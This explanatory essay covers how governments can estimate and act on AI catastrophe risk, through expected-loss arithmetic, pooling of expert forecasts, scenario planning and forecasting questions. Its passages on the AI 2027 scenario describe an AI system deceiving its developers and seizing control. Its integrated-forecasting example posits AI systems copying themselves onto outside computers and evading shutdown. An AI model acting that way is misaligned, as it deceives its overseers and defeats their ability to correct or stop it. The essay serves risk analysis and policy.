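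A second reply is that officials have to rely on a probability even if they never state one. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants in congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. Published estimates at least let them see where they differ. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related point that doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch or wait.

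You can often work out roughly what probability of disaster an official's decision implies. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If *p* is the chance of the disaster without the safeguard, the safeguard would save an expected 0.5 × *p* × $10 trillion, which equals its cost when *p* is 0.02%. Officials who go by expected loss and reject the safeguard are therefore acting as if the chance were below 0.02%, even if they have never written down a number. They may also reject it for other reasons, such as doubting that it would work.

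Officials may not need to settle the disagreement to use this calculation, because they only need to know whether the risk is above or below the break-even point. The sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are both well above 0.02%, so either estimate would justify buying the safeguard. If it cost $250 billion, however, the break-even point would be 5%, and only the concerned group's estimate would justify buying it. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Disputed probabilities can therefore support cheap precautions fairly well, but they are a much weaker basis for expensive or coercive ones, which worry Narayanan and Kapoor most.

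### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low estimates need a correction that higher ones mostly don't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they really give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

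The overall probability of an AI catastrophe is the sum of two parts. The first is the experts' figure multiplied by the chance that they are right. The second is the risk if they are wrong, multiplied by the chance that they are wrong.

Suppose a safety team calculates that an AI system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the team's argument is seriously flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the total risk is 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 11 in a million. About 10 of those 11 come from the possible flaw, so checking the argument would improve the estimate more than refining the calculation would.

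A 1 in 1,000 chance that a scientific paper has a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

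Safety arguments for particle colliders have failed too. Physicists had argued that a collider in New York State couldn't destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Moon and stars are still there. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in this reasoning. Observers can only exist where their planet has survived, so they would see the same reassuring evidence even if such disasters were common elsewhere. The researchers repaired the argument and still found the risk to be minute. So even when a safety argument is flawed, its conclusion can be true and the risk may be small.

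A calculation cannot justify a probability of disaster much lower than the chance that it contains a mistake, unless disaster would be very unlikely even with the mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster, but nobody can be that sure a calculation has no errors.

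If an estimate of one in a million is wrong, the true risk is nearly always higher, because there is almost no room for it to be lower. If an estimate of 99% is wrong, the true risk is usually lower. Allowing for errors barely changes estimates in between, and Ord and colleagues suggest that it might turn 10% into 10.001%. A second, independent argument for safety also helps. If it too had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both would fail only once in a million cases, and the total in the safety team's example would fall back to about one in a million. Two arguments that share an assumption would give much less protection.

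The correction can matter for the AI estimates too if we use less generous figures. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind any estimate is badly wrong, and that the risk would then be 10%. An estimate of 0.1% rises to about 0.6%, while an estimate of 25% falls only to 24.25%. But an experienced forecaster who says 0.1% may already have allowed for being wrong, in which case correcting the figure would count the same doubt twice.

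The correction also depends on the risk if the argument fails, which nobody can calculate. In the safety team's example, assuming that risk is 0.01% instead of 1% reduces the total from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point against forecasters who try to allow for "unknown unknowns". We can't use a model to calculate how likely it is to be wrong, or how great the risk would be if it were, so the corrected estimate is partly a guess. It is still better than the uncorrected one, which treats the chance of error as zero.

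### Combining estimates

Officials may want to combine several expert estimates into one, but the result depends heavily on the method. If three experts give 0.1%, 1% and 25%, the mean is 8.7% and the median is 1%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 1.5%. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so a probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. This method multiplies the three experts' odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability.

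None of these methods is simply the correct one. The mean makes sense if you think one of the three experts is right and each is equally likely to be. It depends almost entirely on the most worried expert's estimate. If that estimate were 50% instead of 25%, the mean would rise to 17%, while the geometric mean of odds would rise only to about 2.1% and the median wouldn't change.

The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low estimates. If the most sceptical expert said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, it would fall from 1.5% to 0.3%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. If any expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others said.

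Lohn recommends a version of this method, called logarithmic pooling, for experts who have read the same evidence and judged it differently. One advantage is that it handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery leads every expert to double their odds, the pooled odds double too, which isn't generally true of a plain average. Experts with independent evidence need another method, because each knows something the others don't. If two such experts give 15% and 20%, and both have good evidence that a catastrophe probably won't happen, their combined estimate should be lower than either. Lohn's calculation gives 4.2%.

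A pooled estimate depends as much on which experts are chosen as on how their estimates are combined. Adding a second sceptic with an estimate of 0.1% to the original three experts would lower the mean from 8.7% to about 6.6% and the median from 1% to 0.55%. An official who receives a single pooled figure should ask for the individual estimates, the method used to combine them and the reason for choosing those experts.

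### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's main proposal is to stop using one number for several purposes and to add two others, Belief and Plausibility. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. For the half-seen die, the Belief in a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6, with the usual probability estimate of 1/3 in between.

An expert can describe an AI catastrophe in the same way by dividing 100% among evidence that it will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these shares are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn converts the shares to a probability by dividing the evidence in favour by all the evidence, leaving out ignorance. Very different states of knowledge can therefore produce the same 25%, as the first two rows below show. In the third row, the expert says "25%" but means Belief.

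| For | Against | Unknown | Belief | Plausibility | What "25%" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | The expert knows the relevant facts, and the rest is chance |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | The expert knows almost nothing |
| 25% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 100% | There is real evidence for a catastrophe and none against |

These cases call for different responses, because research could teach the expert in the second row a great deal but the expert in the first row little. The third row shows a weakness in Lohn's formula, which gives a probability of 100% when there is no evidence against a catastrophe, however slight the evidence in favour. Officials shouldn't turn the shares back into a single probability when most of the total is ignorance.

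The method could also show what a disagreement is about. The sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% are mathematically compatible with the same Belief, 0.05%. In that case, the sceptics would think they had strong evidence against a catastrophe, while the concerned group would think there was little evidence either way. Lohn doubts that this fully explains the disagreement, because the concerned group did cite positive reasons for worry, such as the extinction of less intelligent species. Nobody asked the participants the extra question that would have settled it. Lohn therefore suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe happening.

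The shares are still as subjective as the probabilities were, and experts have had less practice estimating them. Different ways of combining them can also give very different results. If two experts say 15% and 20%, and an analyst treats the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the analyst treats the remainder as evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. Lohn acknowledges that such differences are an important shortcoming.

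A government can't decide what to do from Belief and Plausibility alone, either. With the second row's figures, a catastrophe that would kill a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths if officials use the Belief and 997,000 if they use the Plausibility. They would need a separate rule for deciding what to do when the probability is disputed.

Officials would also need to know how much a given measure would reduce the risk, which they can't learn from an estimate of the overall danger. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid. If everyone were sure that governments would deflect it, the chance of a collision would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Similarly, some of the concerned participants in the 2023 study lowered their estimates of AI catastrophe because policymakers had started to pay attention, so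 those estimates already included part of the policy response they were supposed to inform. Officials should ask forecasters for two estimates, one with the proposed measure and one without it.

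## What do scenarios add, and how do they mislead?

Scenarios show officials how an AI catastrophe could begin and who would have to stop it, which they can't learn from even a well-founded probability. Scenarios can also get a government to think about dangers it would otherwise have ignored, but a well-told story tends to make a danger seem likelier than the evidence supports.

### How planners build a set of scenarios

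In the 1950s, Herman Kahn and other strategists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began writing scenarios to work out how a nuclear war might start and unfold, since no two nuclear powers had fought one. The oil company Shell adopted the method around 1970. Its planners, led by Pierre Wack, described a future in which oil-producing countries forced up oil prices, so Shell's managers had already thought about a price shock when one came in 1973. Consultants still cite this case, though one success can't show how often the method works.

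The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, applied a modern version of the method to AI. In *The future of AI*, CFG tells five stories about the next few years, each with two endings, and invites policymakers to test their plans against all of them. CFG began by listing 25 uncertain developments that could change major policy or investment decisions. It then set aside those that were mainly causes or effects of others, which left nine. It dropped mass unemployment, for example, because that depends largely on how capable AI becomes.

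The team turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a definite threshold. For example, will AI agents be able to make AI research at least three times faster? Will at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, make a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models?

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team discarded any pairs or triplets of answers it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought neither government would make AI a top security priority without the rapid gains that automation would bring. Ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations, so a few such judgements shorten the list quickly. The team sorted the remaining combinations into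 about ten types of future, and the published stories have ten endings. Planners call this method morphological analysis, and the UK government also used it for its AI scenarios for 2030.

In the story "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data and progress stalls by late 2026. The leading company then gambles on one last enormous training run. In the first ending, the results disappoint and investment collapses, but cheap open models, which anyone can download and modify, make useful AI widely available. In the second ending, the run succeeds, and four months later a rival releases an open model that is about as good. Outsiders remove its safeguards by December 2027, and criminals use it to attack shops, transport networks and local governments.

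Suppose a minister uses the two endings to test a proposed ban on releasing powerful open models. In the first ending, the ban might deprive people of useful tools and prevent little harm. In the second, it could prevent the attacks, but only if it came before the release, because nobody can recall a model people have already downloaded. Better cyber defences for small firms and town halls would help in both endings.

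The Plateau story is already out of date, since AI progress didn't stall in 2026. CFG presented the story as plausible without giving it a probability, so it doesn't count as a failed forecast.

Readers can't tell from the set of scenarios how likely anything in it is. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. Because CFG removed those cases, powerful open models always cause trouble in the scenarios, and a reader might conclude that they usually would in reality. CFG also concludes that futures without disruption are unlikely. That may well be true, but the argument for it has to come from what AI can already do, because scenarios chosen this way can't establish it.

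### The story in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells one story in much greater detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded a small research group, the AI Futures Project, to produce it. The group expected superhuman AI to change the world more in the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and wanted to show concretely how that could happen. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", whereas CFG wanted a varied set of futures for testing policies.

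In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates programming and then AI research itself. During 2027 its system Agent-4 makes the company's research 50 times faster, but OpenBrain isn't sure that Agent-4 shares its goals, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues anyway, and AI systems take control and kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, which the group added later to show a more hopeful outcome, the company restrains Agent-4 and people stay in charge.

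The title suggested more confidence about the date than the authors had. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but at publication Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to Lifland (2026), *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that only about one in five futures would move faster.

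The most likely year for human-level AI to arrive can come well before the median year. Suppose someone gives it a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 30%, and the median falls in 2029.

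AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* attributes part of the gap to shocks that the story leaves out. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, a writer who chooses the most likely option at every step includes none of them. But if the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Leaving out such shocks makes the story smoother, and in this case faster, than what will probably happen.

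Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks. Marcus writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Vice President Vance mentioned the scenario and the *New York Times* praised it. Few tables of probabilities attract as much attention, which is a good reason to write stories but also to worry about how people read them.

### How the story has held up

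*AI 2027* contained enough dates and numbers for people to check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the story. The story predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

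The 65% depends on how the two authors averaged their results. They first grouped the predictions into categories, whereas counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They also judged most of the story's non-numerical predictions to be on pace. But they were judging their own predictions, and deciding whether AI agents "struggle to get widespread usage" leaves more room for generosity than reading a test score.

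In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace. They thought the early 2026 section, on the automation of coding, had been very accurate. The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", looked more like a miss, since the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. The AI Futures Project considers its forecast of public attention to AI its biggest numerical error, because the survey it had chosen to measure that attention showed no increase.

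Over the same period, the group's forecasts for human-level AI moved years later and then began to move earlier again. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the beginning of 2035. Both then began to shift back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount that the story had placed five months later. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These figures assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group adopted that assumption consistently only in August 2026, so the older dates are not strictly comparable.

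The changing forecasts confused people who had followed only the headlines. When the forecast timelines lengthened, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, declared the scenario postponed and wrote that human-level AI would not arrive in President Trump's second term. Marcus reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. A year later, the same forecasters thought human-level AI might well arrive within 14 months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, although many others remain sceptical. A government that had relaxed in late 2025 because the forecast dates moved back would already have had to reverse course.

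The scenario's predictions that have been rated well so far are about AI improving and companies making money from it. Extending existing trends could produce much of the same forecast. Nobody can yet assess the part that leads to catastrophe, in which an AI system deceives its developers and takes over.

Soon after the story appeared, the researcher Jan Kulveit, an outsider, bet $800 against the group's $100 that by April 2028 it would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo had written in 2021. Kulveit profits on average only if the new story has less than a 1 in 9 chance of proving at least as accurate as the old one. A colleague of Kokotajlo's, who announced the bet on the group's blog, thought the odds were so bad for the group that it was practically giving Kulveit money.

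### What the critics said

Critics most often complained that the title and the storytelling drew attention away from the stated uncertainty. Newspapers and magazines ran headlines claiming that an expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing the date. Lifland replied that the group had never been confident about 2027 and had said so several times. The group contacted the publications, but only one responded, and it denied any error.

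The press misreported the forecasts, but the mistake was easy to foresee. When Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, the group considered setting the story a year later, but decided that the rewrite would take too long and barely change the implications. It put the later medians in a footnote and did not add a clear explanation to the introduction until November 2025, more than seven months after publication, when most readers had already seen the scenario.

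Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and argued that events would almost certainly not go exactly as described. That is true of every detailed story about the future, including one in which nothing much changes. His stronger objection is that the reasoning behind the predicted speed was thin.

Steve Newman developed that objection using Amdahl's law, a computing rule for how much a job can be sped up when part of it stays slow. The group had estimated that human researchers would take about a century to develop superintelligence, and that AI would cut that to about a year. If 5% of the work couldn't be sped up, that part alone would take five years. Ryan Greenblatt replied that an AI better than the best human researchers could do any task they do, so no task would be left for slow humans. But he agreed that a shortage of computing power for experiments could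 be a serious bottleneck. The disagreement is still open, but it is now about something researchers can measure. This dispute would have been hard to have if the group had published only a date.

### Why detailed stories seem too likely

In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability on average, which is a mistake because every future containing both events also contains the break in relations. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. People probably made the mistake because the invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to picture.

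A long story can lead readers into the fallacy even if every step is plausible. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. A careful reader will agree that each step is likely, but the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even at 95% a step, the whole story has only about a 60% chance. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), Lifland accepts that adding detail makes a story less likely, but argues that it also makes the story more useful.

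Philip Tetlock, the superforecasting pioneer, tested how working through scenarios affects experts' probability estimates (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005; summarised by the economist Bryan Caplan for Econlib). Political experts imagined various ways Canada might break up, and did a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. Beforehand, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome will occur. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

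Scaling such figures down so that they add up to 100% doesn't repair them on its own. Suppose an expert starts by giving Canada a 75% chance of holding together and a 25% chance of breaking up. After imagining how Quebec might leave and how Alberta might then drift towards the United States, the expert raises these to 80% and 78%. Scaled down, they become 51% and 49%. The estimated chance of a breakup has nearly doubled, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

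The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than their probabilities adding up to 158%, which is wrong whatever happens. Quebec rejected independence in 1995 by little more than one percentage point, so it wasn't foolish to think a break-up quite likely.

The specialists among those Tetlock calls "foxes" did worst. Foxes draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory. The hedgehogs were too dogmatic to take the odder stories seriously, which protected them. A government would naturally invite open-minded specialists to a scenario exercise, but the exercise may distort their probability estimates most. Reading *AI 2027* could have a larger or smaller effect, because it tells one story with two endings, whereas Tetlock's experts explored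 many branches.

### Different routes to the same ending

A catastrophe can be likely even when a detailed story about how it happens is unlikely. Perhaps only three steps in the ten-step scenario are needed to cause the catastrophe, and the others only make the story vivid. The chance of all three happening is 0.8³, or 51%, and any other route to the same catastrophe would add to that.

*AI 2027* already provides a small example. The Chinese government hasn't merged the country's AI projects as it does in the scenario, but the automation of coding has gone ahead. Someone who had multiplied the probabilities of the two predictions would have found the chance of both happening, which was of little interest, and might have mistaken it for the chance of automated coding.

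Sceptics can also mislead, by dividing an event into so many steps that multiplying their probabilities makes it look nearly impossible. This is especially easy if they forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have already happened. If AI has already taken over most of a company's research, for instance, the company is much more likely than it is today to find AI hard to do without.

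There may also be many routes to safety. The company in the story could notice the deception earlier, a market crash could delay the process, or the AI system could turn out to be harmless. Officials therefore have to ask which steps a disaster requires and how likely those steps are, rather than count how many routes to disaster someone can imagine.

### Using a story to find gaps in a policy

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes using scenarios to find weaknesses in a policy, which can work even if the scenario never comes true. It recommends that anyone with a proposal try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interest. If nobody can write a plausible scenario in which the policy solves the hard problems, that is a serious warning sign.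 A scenario in which it does solve them is much weaker evidence that the policy would work.

Many American proposals aim to build human-level AI before China does. Someone who writes this out as a story has to decide what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology, or enjoy faster growth until China caught up. A policymaker who can't choose among these doesn't yet have a plan. Similarly, if AI can do all office work, someone writing a story about retraining workers has to say which jobs they are retraining for and how long it will be before AI can do those too.

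The group caught one of its own mistakes this way. While preparing a story about how the United States should respond to advanced AI, its members wanted the US and China to agree to pause development before AI could outperform the best programmers. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. They added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story to develop that technology, and changed their real policy priorities too.

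This discovery doesn't depend on how probable the story is. Two rivals would struggle to keep an agreement that neither can check, whether they have a 5% or a 50% chance of signing one.

How much to spend on closing a gap, however, depends on the probability. A crash programme for checking compliance is worth more if an agreement has a 50% chance than if it has a 5% chance. People who have just spent months writing a story about an agreement are poor judges of that chance. The group acknowledges this danger in a footnote, noting that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them.

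A scenario can also make a good policy look useless. The group argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would achieve little in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain must choose between losing control of its AI and losing the race to China. But suppose that scenario has a 10% chance of happening, and there is a 60% chance of a future in which criminals misuse AI and courts can still make companies pay. Liability could do a great deal of good in the second case. The group accepts that a supporter of liability may expect a different future, and says the exercise at least makes that disagreement explicit.

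Scenario writers also have to guess how people will behave. One reader objected that a story in which every country follows its interests could be misleading, because governments often act on pride or impulse, and gave American tariffs as an example. A writer can deal with this by changing one decision at a time and checking whether the policy still works, such as by asking what would happen if the head of the leading company secretly wanted to be a dictator.

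The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk is that people will fix on one story, and it recommends writing several with different starting points. That should stop a government from preparing for only one future, but it may not prevent inflated probabilities. Tetlock's experts considered many futures, and doing so pushed their probabilities to a total of 158%. Officials would do better to write down their probabilities before the exercise and change them afterwards only if they have learned a new fact, such as that a technology they were counting on doesn't exist.

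## How can forecasts and scenarios be combined?

A set of scenarios does not show which future is coming, and a forecast covers only one narrow event. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) proposed combining the two. Planners first write several scenarios for the distant future. They then look for possible events in the next year or two that would be more likely if the world were heading toward one scenario rather than the others, and forecasters estimate the chance of each event. As the estimates change and the events either happen or don't, officials learn which scenario the world is moving toward.

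The questions have to be about the near future, because even the best forecasters do little better than guesswork on events three to five years away. They also have to be clear enough that someone who could see the future could answer them without asking what they meant, which Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test. The questions a government really wants answered, such as how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, usually fail this test, so a cluster of precise questions has to stand in for each one.

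Scoblic and Tetlock use four RAND scenarios for China in 2050 as their example, ranging from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". For the triumphant one, they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened, but that is little evidence about 2050. Suppose the triumphant scenario had a 25% chance, and that China had a 10% chance of taking the island if the scenario was going to come true and a 2% chance otherwise. Taking the island would have raised the scenario's probability to 63%, but not taking it lowers the probability only to 23%. Such questions can therefore warn that a scenario has become more likely, but even a long series of negative answers is only weak reassurance that it won't happen.

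American intelligence analysts have kept lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements, since the 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock think clusters of forecasting questions are better than these lists because an analyst can't stretch a precise question to fit a favourite scenario, and because the forecast probability of an event can rise before the event happens. Someone still has to choose the questions, and people are bad at recognising which events matter. Axios' *A new science of prediction* cites the 2012 paper on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which journalists ignored and which later led to a Nobel Prize. Asking varied questions limits the damage from one bad choice, but it doesn't help if everyone overlooks the same development.

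The journal *Foresight* reprinted the proposal in 2021 with six commentaries. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) report in their reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, that several of the commentators doubted the two methods could be combined under deep uncertainty, because risk can be quantified but uncertainty perhaps can't. This objection is weak against the short-range questions, since forecasters have a track record on those. It is much stronger against the step from an answer to a scenario, because nobody will ever be able to check the 10% and the 2%, even though anyone can check whether China took the island.

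### Integrated strategic forecasting

In 2026, RAND and Metaculus published a fuller procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. The project's managers first agree on the topic, time span and aims with the officials who will use the results. A team then writes scenarios in the usual way and breaks each one down into drivers (the forces that would bring it about) and signals (visible signs that a driver is getting stronger or weaker). The team turns the signals into questions that forecasters can answer and keeps those with the highest value of information, meaning those whose answers would most help with the decision. A map shows which driver each question belongs to.

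Once forecasts come in, the team uses the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons to update the scenarios. A surprising forecast should prompt the team to re-examine the scenarios' assumptions. The team then briefs policymakers, ideally just before they make plans or budgets, and repeats the process.

Suppose a panel gives a 5% chance to a scenario in which AI systems copy themselves onto outside computers by 2032, nobody can shut them down, and they cause a catastrophe. Whether this happens would depend on what AI systems can do without human help, how well companies contain them, and whether governments can find the computers they run on. The table has one question for each of these drivers, to be settled by the end of 2027. All the figures are invented.

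| Question | Chance of yes if the scenario is coming | Chance of yes if it isn't | Scenario's probability after yes | After no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR report that an AI agent copied itself to an outside server in a test and ran there for a week without human help? | 60% | 15% | 17.4% | 2.4% |
| Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google disclose that one of its models ran on outside computers without permission for over 24 hours? | 30% | 5% | 24.0% | 3.7% |
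| Will a US law require cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone renting more than 1,000 AI chips? | 20% | 40% | 2.6% | 6.6% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a scenario S after a yes:

P(S | yes) = P(yes | S) × P(S) / [P(yes | S) × P(S) + P(yes | not S) × P(not S)].

A yes on the first question would raise the scenario's probability from 5% to 0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95), or 0.03 / 0.1725, which is 17.4%, while a no would lower it to 2.4%. The panel can also update this probability before the end of 2027. Its figures imply a 17% chance of a yes. If forecasters later raise that to 40%, the scenario's probability rises to 0.4 × 17.4% + 0.6 × 2.4%, or about 8.4%, before METR has reported anything.

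If the first two answers were both yes, applying the rule twice would raise the scenario's probability from 5% to 56%. But this would count some of the evidence twice, because an AI system that can copy itself in a test is also more likely to do it outside one. The panel would have to estimate how likely the second yes was given the first. Scoblic and Tetlock suggest that a government should reconsider its strategy when all the forecasts in a cluster move the same way, but the forecasts may move together because they share a cause.

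The value of information depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a $50 billion safeguard would halve the chance of this catastrophe, which would cost $1 trillion. Based on expected loss, the safeguard is worth buying only if the scenario's probability is above 10%, so at 5% the government would decline. A yes to the first question would raise the probability enough that the safeguard would save an expected $87 billion, a net gain of $37 billion. Since a yes has a 17% chance, waiting for the answer is worth about $6.4 billion on average, provided the safeguard still works if the government buys it that late. Neither answer to the question about cloud companies would push the probability above 10%, so that answer alone is worth nothing for this decision.

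These calculations won't settle an argument between people whose initial estimates are far apart. Someone who started at 0.1% and accepted every other figure in the table would reach only 0.4% if the answer to the first question were yes.

Metaculus had tried something similar in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Over two days, about 20 forecasters and specialists worked from four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. They identified developments that would lead to each scenario, matched the 20 or so most important with possible policies, and made forecasts. For example, they put the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards computer hardware. Only five or six people answered the average question,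 so one or two of them changing their minds could have produced a gap of that size. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

The workshop also shows why the cycle has to repeat. In one of its scenarios, governments agree to pause AI development when China is at least five years behind and has not yet trained a model as good as GPT-4. Chinese developers passed GPT-4 long ago and now trail the American leaders by months. Anyone still using that scenario to plan for a pause would badly underestimate how much the agreement would depend on China.

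### Pricing imagined catastrophes

Forecasting questions can only track scenarios that someone has already thought of. Carpenter and colleagues start from this problem in their paper on "dark speculation", dividing catastrophic events into those nobody has imagined, those that have been imagined but haven't happened, and those that have happened. Writing a new scenario moves an event from the first group to the second, and estimating its probability and cost lets officials take it into account.

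In Carpenter and colleagues' procedure, an agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe and sends it to a separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how likely the catastrophe is in a given period and how much damage it would do, and they revise their estimates as real events occur. The agency adds the result to its running total, publishes it and writes the next account.

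The total loss follows what mathematicians call a compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

Here X(t) is the total loss over *t* years, N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes occur at random and independently of each other, at an average rate of λ a year. If the average loss per catastrophe is ξ, the expected total loss is λ × *t* × ξ.

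Suppose underwriters judge that an AI-assisted attack would black out a large region once every 50 years on average, at an average cost of $40 billion. Then the annual rate λ is 0.02, and the expected loss is $0.8 billion a year, or $8 billion a decade. Hardly any decade would have losses close to $8 billion. The chance of no attack in ten years is e^(−0.2), or 82%, and decades with at least one attack would cost $44 billion on average.

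An analyst who counted only past events would put the cost of such attacks at zero. Carpenter and colleagues assume that an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically still notices some fraction π of the imagined risk, and therefore underestimates the annual loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is a quarter, the analyst misses $0.6 billion of the $0.8 billion. But they also assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero and that this analyst can't make a better estimate than the underwriters. If underwriters consistently overrate imagined disasters, each new account adds to the error. The mathematics therefore can't show whether dark speculation would work in practice.

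Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and the underwriters apart so that someone can read each account sceptically and, if necessary, give it a probability close to zero. If the underwriters shared the writers' fears, a single inflated estimate could raise the total enough for a regulator to ban or delay AI. This danger is greatest in the early rounds, when few other estimates can dilute a bad one. Even when separated from the writers, underwriters may find a vivid account too believable. An agency could check for this by giving some underwriters only a bare summary and comparing their estimates with those of the others.

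The procedure is modelled on an existing exercise. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, American insurers have to estimate their losses from fictional attacks. In one, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023 and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The insurers had to work out the property damage, the cost of interrupted business and the medical bills of injured workers. The scenario's detail lets a company look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area.

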